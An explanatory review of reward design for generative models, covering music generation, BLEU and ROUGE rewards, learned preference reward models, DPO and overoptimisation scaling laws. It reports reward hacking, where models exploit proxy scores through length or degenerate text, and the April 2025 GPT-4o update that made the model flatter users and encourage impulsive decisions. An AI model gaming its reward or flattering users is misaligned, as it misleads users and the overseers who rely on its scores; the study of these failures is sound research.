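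Both measures have weaknesses. A chord containing all twelve notes would score 100% for harmony, but the researchers checked and found that their models had not produced crowded chords. The versions without a discriminator averaged almost exactly three notes per chord, the size of the simplest chords, compared with 3.28 in real songs. High variety alone is also a poor goal, since the maximum likelihood model scored highest on it but often ignored the melody. The Vendi score also uses one of the networks that supplied the coherence reward, so it is not fully independent of training.

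### What musicians noticed

Wu and colleagues then had 12 experienced musicians play live with three of the systems, without knowing which was which. The musicians played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. After playing with each system, they rated how well its harmony matched their playing, how quickly it adapted, and how much control they felt they had.

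GAPT had the highest average on all three questions, and its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician said of ReaLchords that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". In these sessions, the two systems scored nearly the same on harmony (46.7% for GAPT and 46.2% for ReaLchords), but GAPT scored higher on variety (11.8 against 9.8).

This is better evidence than the automatic scores, because the musicians were using the system for its intended purpose. It doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, though, because GAPT trained on three collections of songs and ReaLchords on only one, and only GAPT had the bonus for spreading probability. The musicians did not try the version of GAPT without a discriminator.

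### Why the hand-written penalties stayed

The researchers also tried removing the four penalties, and the model began to produce invalid sequences that did not follow the required pattern of starting a chord and holding it. The realism reward did not prevent these sequences, although they should be easy for a discriminator to recognise.

Restoring only the format penalty fixed the problem, leaving harmony at 48.8% and variety at 25.1, slightly below the full system. Doubling the weight of every penalty also worsened both measures, to 47.5% and 25.7. The researchers suggest that heavier penalties discouraged chords that broke a rule slightly but sounded reasonable. In this system, the hand-written rules worked best as a modest safeguard against definite faults, with learned rewards covering harmony and style.

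### Rewards from listeners

RL-Duet, ReaLchords and GAPT learned their rewards from finished music, which shows what musicians wrote but not which of two new pieces a listener would prefer. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) started from MusicLM, Google's text-to-music system, and used listeners' preferences directly.

They criticised rule-based rewards for much the same reasons as RL-Duet did, and added that music theory only approximates what people like. Rules about notes would also be hard to apply to audio in any genre, from lo-fi hip-hop to symphonies.

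The first MusicRL model, MusicRL-R, used two automatic rewards. One measured how similar the audio was to its written description, using a network trained to match music with text. The other used a network that predicted how people would rate the sound quality from 1 to 5, regardless of the music itself. Both rewards were learned, but the researchers chose the two qualities and put them on the same scale before combining them, so the weighting still involved some human judgement.

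The second model, MusicRL-U, learned from users. People who tried MusicLM online received two 20-second clips for each description and could award a trophy to the better one. The researchers gave no instructions about what "better" meant. They collected 300,000 comparisons and fitted a reward model to them. For a third model, MusicRL-RU, they trained MusicRL-R further on the users' preferences.

Experienced listeners then compared the models in pairs, with 303 ratings for each pair. Leaving out ties, the results were:

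| Preferred model | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R (automatic rewards) | MusicLM | 83% |
| MusicRL-U (user preferences) | MusicLM | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU (both) | MusicLM | 87% |
| MusicRL-RU (both) | MusicRL-R | 66% |
| MusicRL-RU (both) | MusicRL-U | 62% |

In direct comparisons by listeners, the model trained on automatic rewards and the one trained on user preferences performed about equally well. Both had an average rating of 3.54 out of 5, so the first two figures do not show that automatic rewards worked better. MusicLM averaged 3.07, and the model trained on both kinds of reward averaged 3.82. The 83% excludes ties, which made up 22% of comparisons; 65% were wins and 13% were losses.

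The test may even have favoured the automatic rewards. The researchers asked these listeners to consider how well each clip matched the description, how good it sounded, and how appealing it was overall. Ordinary users seemed to care much less about the first two. The clip that matched the description better won the trophy only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with the higher sound quality score 53.3% of the time, both barely above chance.

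### How much a preference score can capture

The reward model did somewhat better, predicting the user's choice in 60% of held-out comparisons. When the research team judged 156 of the comparisons themselves, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. People's tastes in music differ, which limits how accurately anyone can predict a stranger's choice. The reward model's accuracy fell to 56% with only three to five seconds of a clip as input, so users were probably responding to something that takes longer to emerge than sound quality.

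The model overoptimised the noisy user preference reward in fewer than 2,000 training steps, while the automatic rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. Pushing the preference score too far also made the music match its description much less closely. The researchers chose when to stop training partly by listening to the output.

*Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) notes that the 300,000 comparisons are not public, so other researchers cannot build on them. It also describes Text2midi-InferAlign, which leaves its music generator unchanged and searches for outputs with a high weighted sum of scores for text matching and harmonic consistency. The method improved a standard measure of text matching by 29.4%, but text matching was part of the search objective, so this shows little about whether the music was better.

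In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an open alternative from about 17,500 human-rated pairs in four public datasets. Their reward model chose the preferred clip in 70.9% of held-out pairs. Its accuracy ranged from 67% on the largest dataset to 91% on one where the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in ratings. When two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from a separate benchmark, they agreed with the recorded votes on 19 and 21 pairs, respectively.

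On a benchmark where people rated real recordings highest for musicality, TuneJury ranked them third, behind two versions of an AI system. Few of its training pairs contained real music, so it had little data from which to learn how real and AI-generated music compare.

Kim and colleagues also used the score to improve music generators. In one experiment, they generated 900 clips and trained the generator on the 90 with the highest scores. At the highest learning rate, the average score rose from −0.26 to 0.15, but the output's measured distance from a set of real recordings also rose, from 1.76 to 2.43. When they repeated the process for several rounds at the lowest learning rate, the score fell sharply and was below its starting point by the third round.

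A different technique, which adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts, raised the scores of two generators. TangoFlux, which started with a very low score, also moved closer to real music, but SAO-small, which started with a higher score, moved further away.

*TuneJury* argues that the drift from real music is evidence that the score measures a genuine preference, since random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. This interpretation seems too generous, because a score that measured only loudness would also rise steadily under training while the music drifted away from real recordings. These experiments used only automatic measures, so they cannot show whether people would have enjoyed the higher-scoring music more.

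*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) describes a competition entry that used TuneJury with the same small generator as the 900-clip experiment. Most of the improvement again came from training on the highest-scoring clips. A further short stage of preference tuning produced no gain distinguishable from noise.

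## Translation and summaries: word-overlap scores as a reward

Translation and summarisation have an advantage over music, because for many source texts a person has already written a good translation or summary. A program can compare the model's version with this human one, called the reference. BLEU (2002, for translation) and ROUGE (2004, for summaries) do this by counting shared words and phrases.

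Researchers first used both scores as a cheap way to compare finished systems, and later as rewards. The scores count as hand-written rewards because people chose the formulas, but the formulas contain no rules about grammar, meaning or style. Those can come only from the reference, so a good output scores well only if it happens to use the same words as the reference.

### How BLEU and ROUGE count shared words

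Both scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the output.

BLEU calculates precision separately for runs of one, two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four numbers (the fourth root of their product). It lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference, because otherwise a system could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match.

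ROUGE puts more weight on recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

Suppose the reference is "the new drug is safe for young children", and two systems translate the same source sentence:

- System A: "the new drug is unsafe for young children"
- System B: "young children can take the new medicine safely"

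System B is right and System A has reversed the meaning. GLEU, which *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used as a reward, is the easiest score to work out by hand. It counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with the reference, then takes the smaller of precision and recall. Each of these sentences has eight words and therefore 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26 runs, so precision equals recall. System A shares seven single words, five pairs, three triples and one run of four with the reference, so it scores 16/26, or 0.62. System B shares four single words and two pairs, so it scores 6/26, or 0.23.

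| Score (maximum 1) | A, meaning reversed | B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| GLEU | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2, recall | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L, recall | 0.88 | 0.25 |

System B's translation gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. BLEU was designed for large sets of translations, where this rarely happens. Google's team switched to GLEU because BLEU works badly on single sentences, but GLEU still ranks the dangerous translation first.

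Mistakes like this do less harm when researchers compare two systems over thousands of sentences, since the better system usually shares more words with the references overall. Reward training uses each sentence's score separately, so the mistakes do more harm there.

### Rising scores in translation

MIXER, a 2015 method from Ranzato and colleagues, started with ordinary training. It then kept the human words for most of each sentence and had the model write only the last two or three words, using the overlap score as the reward. The model's share grew by a few words at a time until it was writing the whole sentence.

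On a 100-point scale, MIXER scored 20.7 BLEU on German-to-English translation, compared with 17.7 for maximum likelihood training. On headline generation, it scored 16.2 ROUGE-2, compared with 13.0.

The gains depended on which score was the reward. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored only 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for maximum likelihood training and 9.3 for a model trained on BLEU. If both scores measured the quality of a headline, raising one should not have lowered the other this much. Length may partly explain the drop, because recall favours longer headlines and precision favours shorter ones.

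The evaluation relied on these scores and a few sample headlines. In one news report, Catholic and Protestant youths attacked security forces. MIXER's headline was "hundreds of catholic [unknown word] attacked in north belfast", which sounds as if the Catholics were the victims. It still shares two of the reference's seven word pairs, "in north" and "north belfast".

Google applied the idea to a much larger system built for its production translation service. For each source sentence, it sampled 15 translations and compared each one's score with the average. It also kept a maximum likelihood term in the objective to stabilise training.

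On an English-to-French development set, reward training raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. But the model reached 31.4 without reward training when the search for the best translation was hand-tuned to penalize translations that were short or skipped source words. With similar adjustments, the reward-trained model reached 32.2, so its lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8. Google's team suggested that reward training had already taught the model to cover the whole source sentence.

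The higher BLEU scores did not bring higher human ratings. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) cites Google's system as evidence that training on BLEU does not improve translation quality.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

In summarisation, the gap between score and quality was much wider. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a model on about 287,000 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, along with the summaries the outlets had published with them. For each article, the model wrote one summary by always choosing the most probable word and another by sampling. Training made the words of the sampled summary more likely if its ROUGE-L score was the higher of the two, and less likely if it was the lower.

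To guard against reward hacking, they also tried a mixed objective, which combined the ROUGE reward with maximum likelihood training.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the first three sentences | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 |
| Maximum likelihood only | 38.3 | 14.8 | 35.5 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.2 | 15.8 | 39.1 |
| Both | 39.9 | 15.8 | 36.9 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone scored highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. Human raters placed it below the model trained only by maximum likelihood, and they rated the model trained on both objectives best for readability and relevance. The maximum likelihood term worked much like a KL penalty, but it kept the model close to human writing rather than to a reference model.

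Paulus and colleagues also addressed repetition more directly. They noticed that human summaries almost never contain the same three-word sequence twice, so they blocked the model from repeating one during generation. The melody study did not test this kind of simple ban.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, found a more severe case of the same failure with a different summariser. Training on ROUGE-L raised that score from 37.4 to 41.6, but the closely related ROUGE-2 score fell from 17.8 to 16.3. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10. Average readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14, while relevance fell only from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries often started sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text.

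Scialom and colleagues then added a reward based on questions. A program hides a name in a sentence of the article, and a question-answering system predicts the missing name from the summary alone. The summary scores well if the system predicts the right name with high confidence. They combined these scores with ROUGE-L, using weights fitted to human ratings of earlier summaries.

With this reward, readability was 6.96, close to the original model's, and relevance rose to 6.21. When every part of the reward had the same weight, readability dropped to 5.94. The choice of weights mattered a great deal, as it did with the melody rules, but here the weights came from human ratings. The maximum likelihood term also had a much larger weight than in the mixed objective of Paulus and colleagues, which may have helped keep the summaries readable.

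### The same gain from a constant reward

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues questioned whether the reward caused even the gains in BLEU. They trained a German-to-English system with a reward based on BLEU, which raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, BLEU rose to 30.72.

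A constant reward contains no information about quality, but it can still change the model. REINFORCE, the algorithm Choshen and colleagues used, makes each sampled token more likely whenever its reward is positive. These changes cancel out on average, but in a single run they compound, because a token that gains probability is more likely to be sampled again. Probability then concentrates on the tokens that were already likely. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect, and pointed to earlier work in which simply sharpening a language model's probabilities had improved its scores.

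Another of their tests supports this explanation. They subtracted a constant from the reward to make its average zero, which removes the general push towards whatever the model samples. In theory, this should have sped up learning, but the system stopped learning.

The model learned so little from the reward because only the tokens it samples are rewarded. In a simulation with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, Choshen and colleagues gave the correct token a reward of 2, the ten tokens the model initially ranked highest a reward of 1, and all others 0. After 100,000 training steps, the correct token had become the most probable only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million steps. When the real system did not rank the reference word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time.

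*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) later narrowed the conclusion. It found that reward training generally gains little when a system is trained further on the kind of text it has already learned from. This might explain why a constant reward did just as well, since a useful reward had little room to do better.

The choice of algorithm also matters. In *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022) sampled up to 12 different translations of each source sentence and scored them relative to one another. Comparing each translation with an average over many sentences would make nearly every translation of a hard sentence look bad and nearly every translation of an easy one look good. Under their method, the model would learn nothing from a constant reward because all the translations would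 tie.

Their method raised average BLEU across nine translation tasks from 25.9 to 27.8, while REINFORCE left it at 25.8. A translation model can therefore learn from a reward, at least about how to raise BLEU. The constant-reward test still shows that a score can rise after reward training for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures.

### A learned metric as the reward

Shu and colleagues kept the reference but replaced the counting formula with BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT can credit a synonym and penalise a wrong word that changes the meaning, whereas BLEU treats all words that aren't in the reference alike. The translation model produced ten candidates for each source sentence, and training raised the probability of the candidate BLEURT ranked best relative to the one it ranked worst.

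| Into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.21 | 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.11 | 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.20 | 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.81 | 20.75 |

The paper describes the Japanese result as a 31% improvement in BLEURT, but this percentage means little because BLEURT scores have no fixed range and can be negative. The gain was 0.048, a tenth of the standard deviation of scores for individual translations (0.48). The wording changed far more than this small gain would imply, with the new Japanese translations differing from the old ones by about 12 tokens per sentence in a dataset whose sentences average 26 words.

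Shu and colleagues then asked workers on Mechanical Turk to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese, with 50 sentences per language and three workers for each. The workers judged coverage (whether any meaning was missing), adequacy (whether the meaning was right) and fluency, mostly by comparing the translations with the reference.

The BLEURT-trained model beat the original on coverage in 23% of comparisons, lost in 17%, and tied in the rest. It won 24% and lost 22% on adequacy, and had equal wins and losses on fluency. For Japanese alone, it won 26% and lost 29% on adequacy.

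The paper overstates the coverage result by calling it "a clear sign" of improvement. The lead is about nine sentences out of 150, which could easily be due to chance. Workers also preferred the BLEU-trained model to the original on adequacy, by 26% to 16%, but they narrowly preferred the BLEURT-trained model when they compared the two trained models directly.

More convincingly, the translations did not turn into nonsense the way the ROUGE-trained summaries had. Readers noticed little difference despite a loss of eight BLEU points, which would normally suggest a badly damaged system. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They considered 25 better than the originals, 10 about the same and 5 worse. However, they found that BLEURT behaved oddly with rare words. In one case, replacing one wrong surname with another changed the score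 considerably.

### When the same score trains and judges a system

Once a score has served as a reward, it is no longer a fair test of the system, a problem known in translation as metric interference. For example, Donato and colleagues trained the same German-to-English model on each of six scores, and on an average of all six, then measured each version on every score. ChrF, one of the six, counts shared runs of characters rather than words.

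| Reward | BLEU | ChrF | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.1 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| ChrF | 32.0 | 56.5 | 59.0 |
| BLEURT | 29.5 | 54.9 | 62.3 |
| Average of all six | 32.2 | 56.0 | 59.9 |

On five of the six scores, the model trained on that score came first. The BLEURT-trained model led on BLEURT by a wide margin and came last on all the others. Its BLEU score was below the 30.1 that the model had before reward training. The comparison included no human ratings, which would be needed to tell whether BLEURT or the other scores ranked this model more accurately.

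Training on the average of all six scores avoided the large losses. However, the other five all measure how closely the wording matches the reference, so the average still mostly rewards similar wording.

BLEURT began as an evaluation metric and was later used as a reward. Gehrmann cites it as one example in arguing that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object. Both take a text and return a number that should agree with human judgement. He found that fewer than 10% of citations in either field went to work in the other, and he argues that researchers in the two fields keep solving the same problems separately.

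To show what reward modelling was missing, he tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with only 550 million parameters, on the hard examples from a reward-model benchmark. The task was to pick which of two translations people had rated higher. On English-to-Chinese translations, CometKiwi chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger language model. From English to German, it scored 68%, against 69% for the best language model in the test. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77%.

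Sharing tools between the two fields also makes metric interference harder to avoid. Gehrmann notes that researchers commonly use metrics to generate training data for reward models and pay little attention to which metrics they use. A system could therefore be tuned to a metric its developers never chose as a reward, and then look better than it is when they test it with that metric.

Using a different judge for the final test helps only if it makes different mistakes. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were supported by their source articles, and compared the answers with human labels on 7,793 examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, although human raters agree with one another only 73% of the time on this task. The language models' answers correlated at most 0.50 with the human labels, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated metric trained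 on labels of the same kind. The two models probably rely on similar features of the text, so a summariser trained to satisfy one would likely score well with the other even if its summaries were no more accurate.

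## Summaries and chat: a reward learned from human comparisons

BLEU and ROUGE need a human-written reference for every source text. A reward model fitted to people's judgements of outputs can score new outputs without a reference, and nobody has to write down what makes a summary good. Researchers showed in 2019 and 2020 that this approach works better than ROUGE for summaries, and companies now use it to train chat assistants.

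### How well ROUGE picks out good summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, first measured how badly a new reward was needed. They used ratings that another team had collected of summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Each article had five summaries, one by a person and four by automatic systems, and five workers rated each summary from −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article.

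Selecting summaries by ROUGE-L found 43% of the good ones, and only 39% of the selected summaries were good. Choosing two of the five summaries at random would find 40% of the good ones on average. The other reference-based scores did little better, and none reached 50% on either measure.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Ratings are one kind of judgement. Another is to show a person two outputs and ask which is better. The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is

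P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a number for r. Its loss on each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss.

Suppose the network scores summary A at 2.0 and summary B at 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If they chose B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them.

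| Score gap | Chance of preferring the higher-scored output | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can establish that one answer is better than another but not that either is good.

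The formula also assumes that everyone's preferences fit on one scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then under the formula they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the gap between A and B is zero, the same as if nobody could tell them apart.

### A reward from 2,500 ratings

Böhm and colleagues tried fitting a reward model to the ratings, and separately to comparisons between pairs of summaries. Five summaries per article make ten pairs, so 500 articles supply 5,000 comparisons, minus any ties. Their best reward model used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn the article and summary into lists of numbers, and a small network to turn those into a score.

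Training on pairs worked slightly better. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Selecting summaries by these scores identified 61% of the good ones, and 56% of the selected summaries were good.

The team then trained the same summariser with each reward and asked three people to rate the results for 20 articles. The average rating was 2.20 out of 3 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE. The learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles and the lower-rated one for 15%, even though it reduced the ROUGE-L score from 38.5 to 37.5. The test was small, but the two systems differed only in the reward used to train them.

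A second test, with 30 articles, also favoured the learned reward but is harder to interpret because it compared different summarisers. The winning system also received a hand-written bonus of 0.5 for each sentence it took from the article's first three. Böhm and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by reading summaries produced with different values, much as Jaques and colleagues had tuned their melody rules by ear.

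### Training on human comparisons at scale

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used far more data and much larger models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers hired people to compare pairs of summaries, trained them with detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The researchers released 64,832 comparisons.

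They started with a language model trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. A copy of this model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, became the reward model. They then used reinforcement learning to train the summariser to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty. The penalty discourages the model from writing the same kind of summary every time and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

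The researchers set β to 0.05 for their final models. If training makes a summary 1,000 times more probable than under the reference model, that summary loses 0.35 points, which is 0.05 times the natural logarithm of 1,000. The larger final model, with 6.7 billion parameters, had a KL divergence of 14, so its average penalty was 0.7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.7 points between two summaries means people choose the higher-scoring one 67% of the time.

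People preferred the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did even better. Labellers gave its summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit users' summaries.

Some of this improvement came from length, since reward training made the summaries longer and a longer summary can cover more of the post. After a statistical correction for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than without the correction. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the imitation-only model of the same size.

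The study also does not show whether comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time. The labellers could have spent the same thousands of hours writing excellent summaries for the model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test that alternative.

### The best of 2,048 summaries

To compare ROUGE with the learned rewards directly, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling: they generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post and selected the one with the highest score under each measure. People then compared the selected summaries with those written by Reddit users. Since the samples came from the same model, any difference in quality came from the score used to choose among them.

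Quality peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. It then fell much faster. This is partly because a summary with a perfect ROUGE score would copy the Reddit user's summary word for word, and people could hardly prefer a copy to the original.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the imitation-only models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward model matched their preferences on 62% of the pairs from the feedback-trained model.

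But the reward model had odd gaps. It scored a summary above a version with the people's roles swapped in about 97% of cases. Yet the larger reward model scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller one usually gave a higher score to a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. It had probably learned that good summaries of Reddit posts often end with a question.

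Such gaps matter under heavy optimisation. In another experiment, with an earlier reward model, the team lowered β in stages and had people judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually, people tended to like a summary less the higher the reward model scored it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated and takes a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning stage for Stiennon's larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

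It relies on a known solution to the problem of maximising reward minus the KL penalty. For any reward r, the best possible model is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model takes the reference model's probabilities, raises them for outputs with a high reward, and lowers them for the rest. Z(x) is practically impossible to calculate because it is a sum over every possible output. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to find the reward for which a given model would be the best one:

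r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The loss for a comparison in which people preferred answer w to answer l is then

−log σ( β · log [ π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ] − β · log [ π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a gap into a probability, as before. Everything in this expression comes from the language model and its frozen copy.

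The KL penalty example, with its dull and lively story endings, shows that the rearranged equation works. With β = 1, a reward of 1 for the lively ending raised its probability from 10% to 23%. Its odds rose from 1:9 to about 1:3.3, a factor of 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, the difference between the two rewards. Someone who saw only the probabilities before and after training could work out this difference.

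DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The change is largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with much simpler and more stable training.

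DPO and similar methods do without a separate reward model, but they still optimize a proxy, because the language model itself contains the learned reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods, using GPT-4 to judge whether the new outputs were better than those in the dataset. The win rate still rose and then fell, as earlier researchers had found with separate reward models.

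### The overoptimisation curves

To draw the curve precisely, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than they could pay people to make, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a large reward model instead. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies, optimised language models against the proxies, and measured how the gold score changed.

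They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score's rise above its starting point was

- R = d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N
- R = d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how quickly quality rises at first, and b measures how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it.

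Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the first formula. The best of six samples then improves the gold score by about 0.75, and the best of 150 improves it by 1, the peak. At 22,000 samples, the improvement has fallen back to about 0.75, although the proxy score has kept rising.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one.

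The experiment probably understates the problem. The gold model and the proxies had the same architecture, so they may have shared mistakes that a person would notice. And the gold score was correct by definition, whereas people sometimes choose answers that only look good.

### Longer answers

A bias toward length is the most familiar flaw in learned rewards. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made a summary longer, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, and human judges preferred it equally often. When the edit made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about 65% of the time.

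Gao and colleagues explain how such a bias can grow. If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in the comparisons, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds. They had seen models give very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

The 2024 study of DPO-type methods added a hand-written length correction to the training objective, but overoptimisation continued and may have got worse. The correction removes only one of the features that the model can exploit. The study also found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

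### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

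The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

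This is the company's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. The account is still plausible. As with MusicRL, people still had to decide how much each reward should count.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but its standard evaluations did not measure sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among their measures, so this one measured much of what training had already rewarded. Testing a translation system with the metric used to train it has the same problem. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user results were positive. It has since said that it will block releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

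### Ensembles, constraints and better data

One proposed remedy is to train several reward models separately and use them as an ensemble. Training can use their average score, as RL-Duet did with its six networks, or their lowest score, so that an output has to score well with all of them. But if all the models learned from comparisons in which people favoured long answers, they will all give long answers higher scores.

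Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* as evidence that ensembles and deliberately cautious scoring can reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The other common remedy is to limit how far the model can move from its starting point. In Gao's experiments, a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a model from moving past the point where the gold score peaks, but it cannot raise the peak, and developers still have to find that point.

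Aouad and colleagues calculated how far it is worth going with a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement cannot exceed

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities inside the braces is smaller sets the limit. If K is smaller, the model has not moved far enough to use what the comparisons contain. If the logarithm is smaller, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

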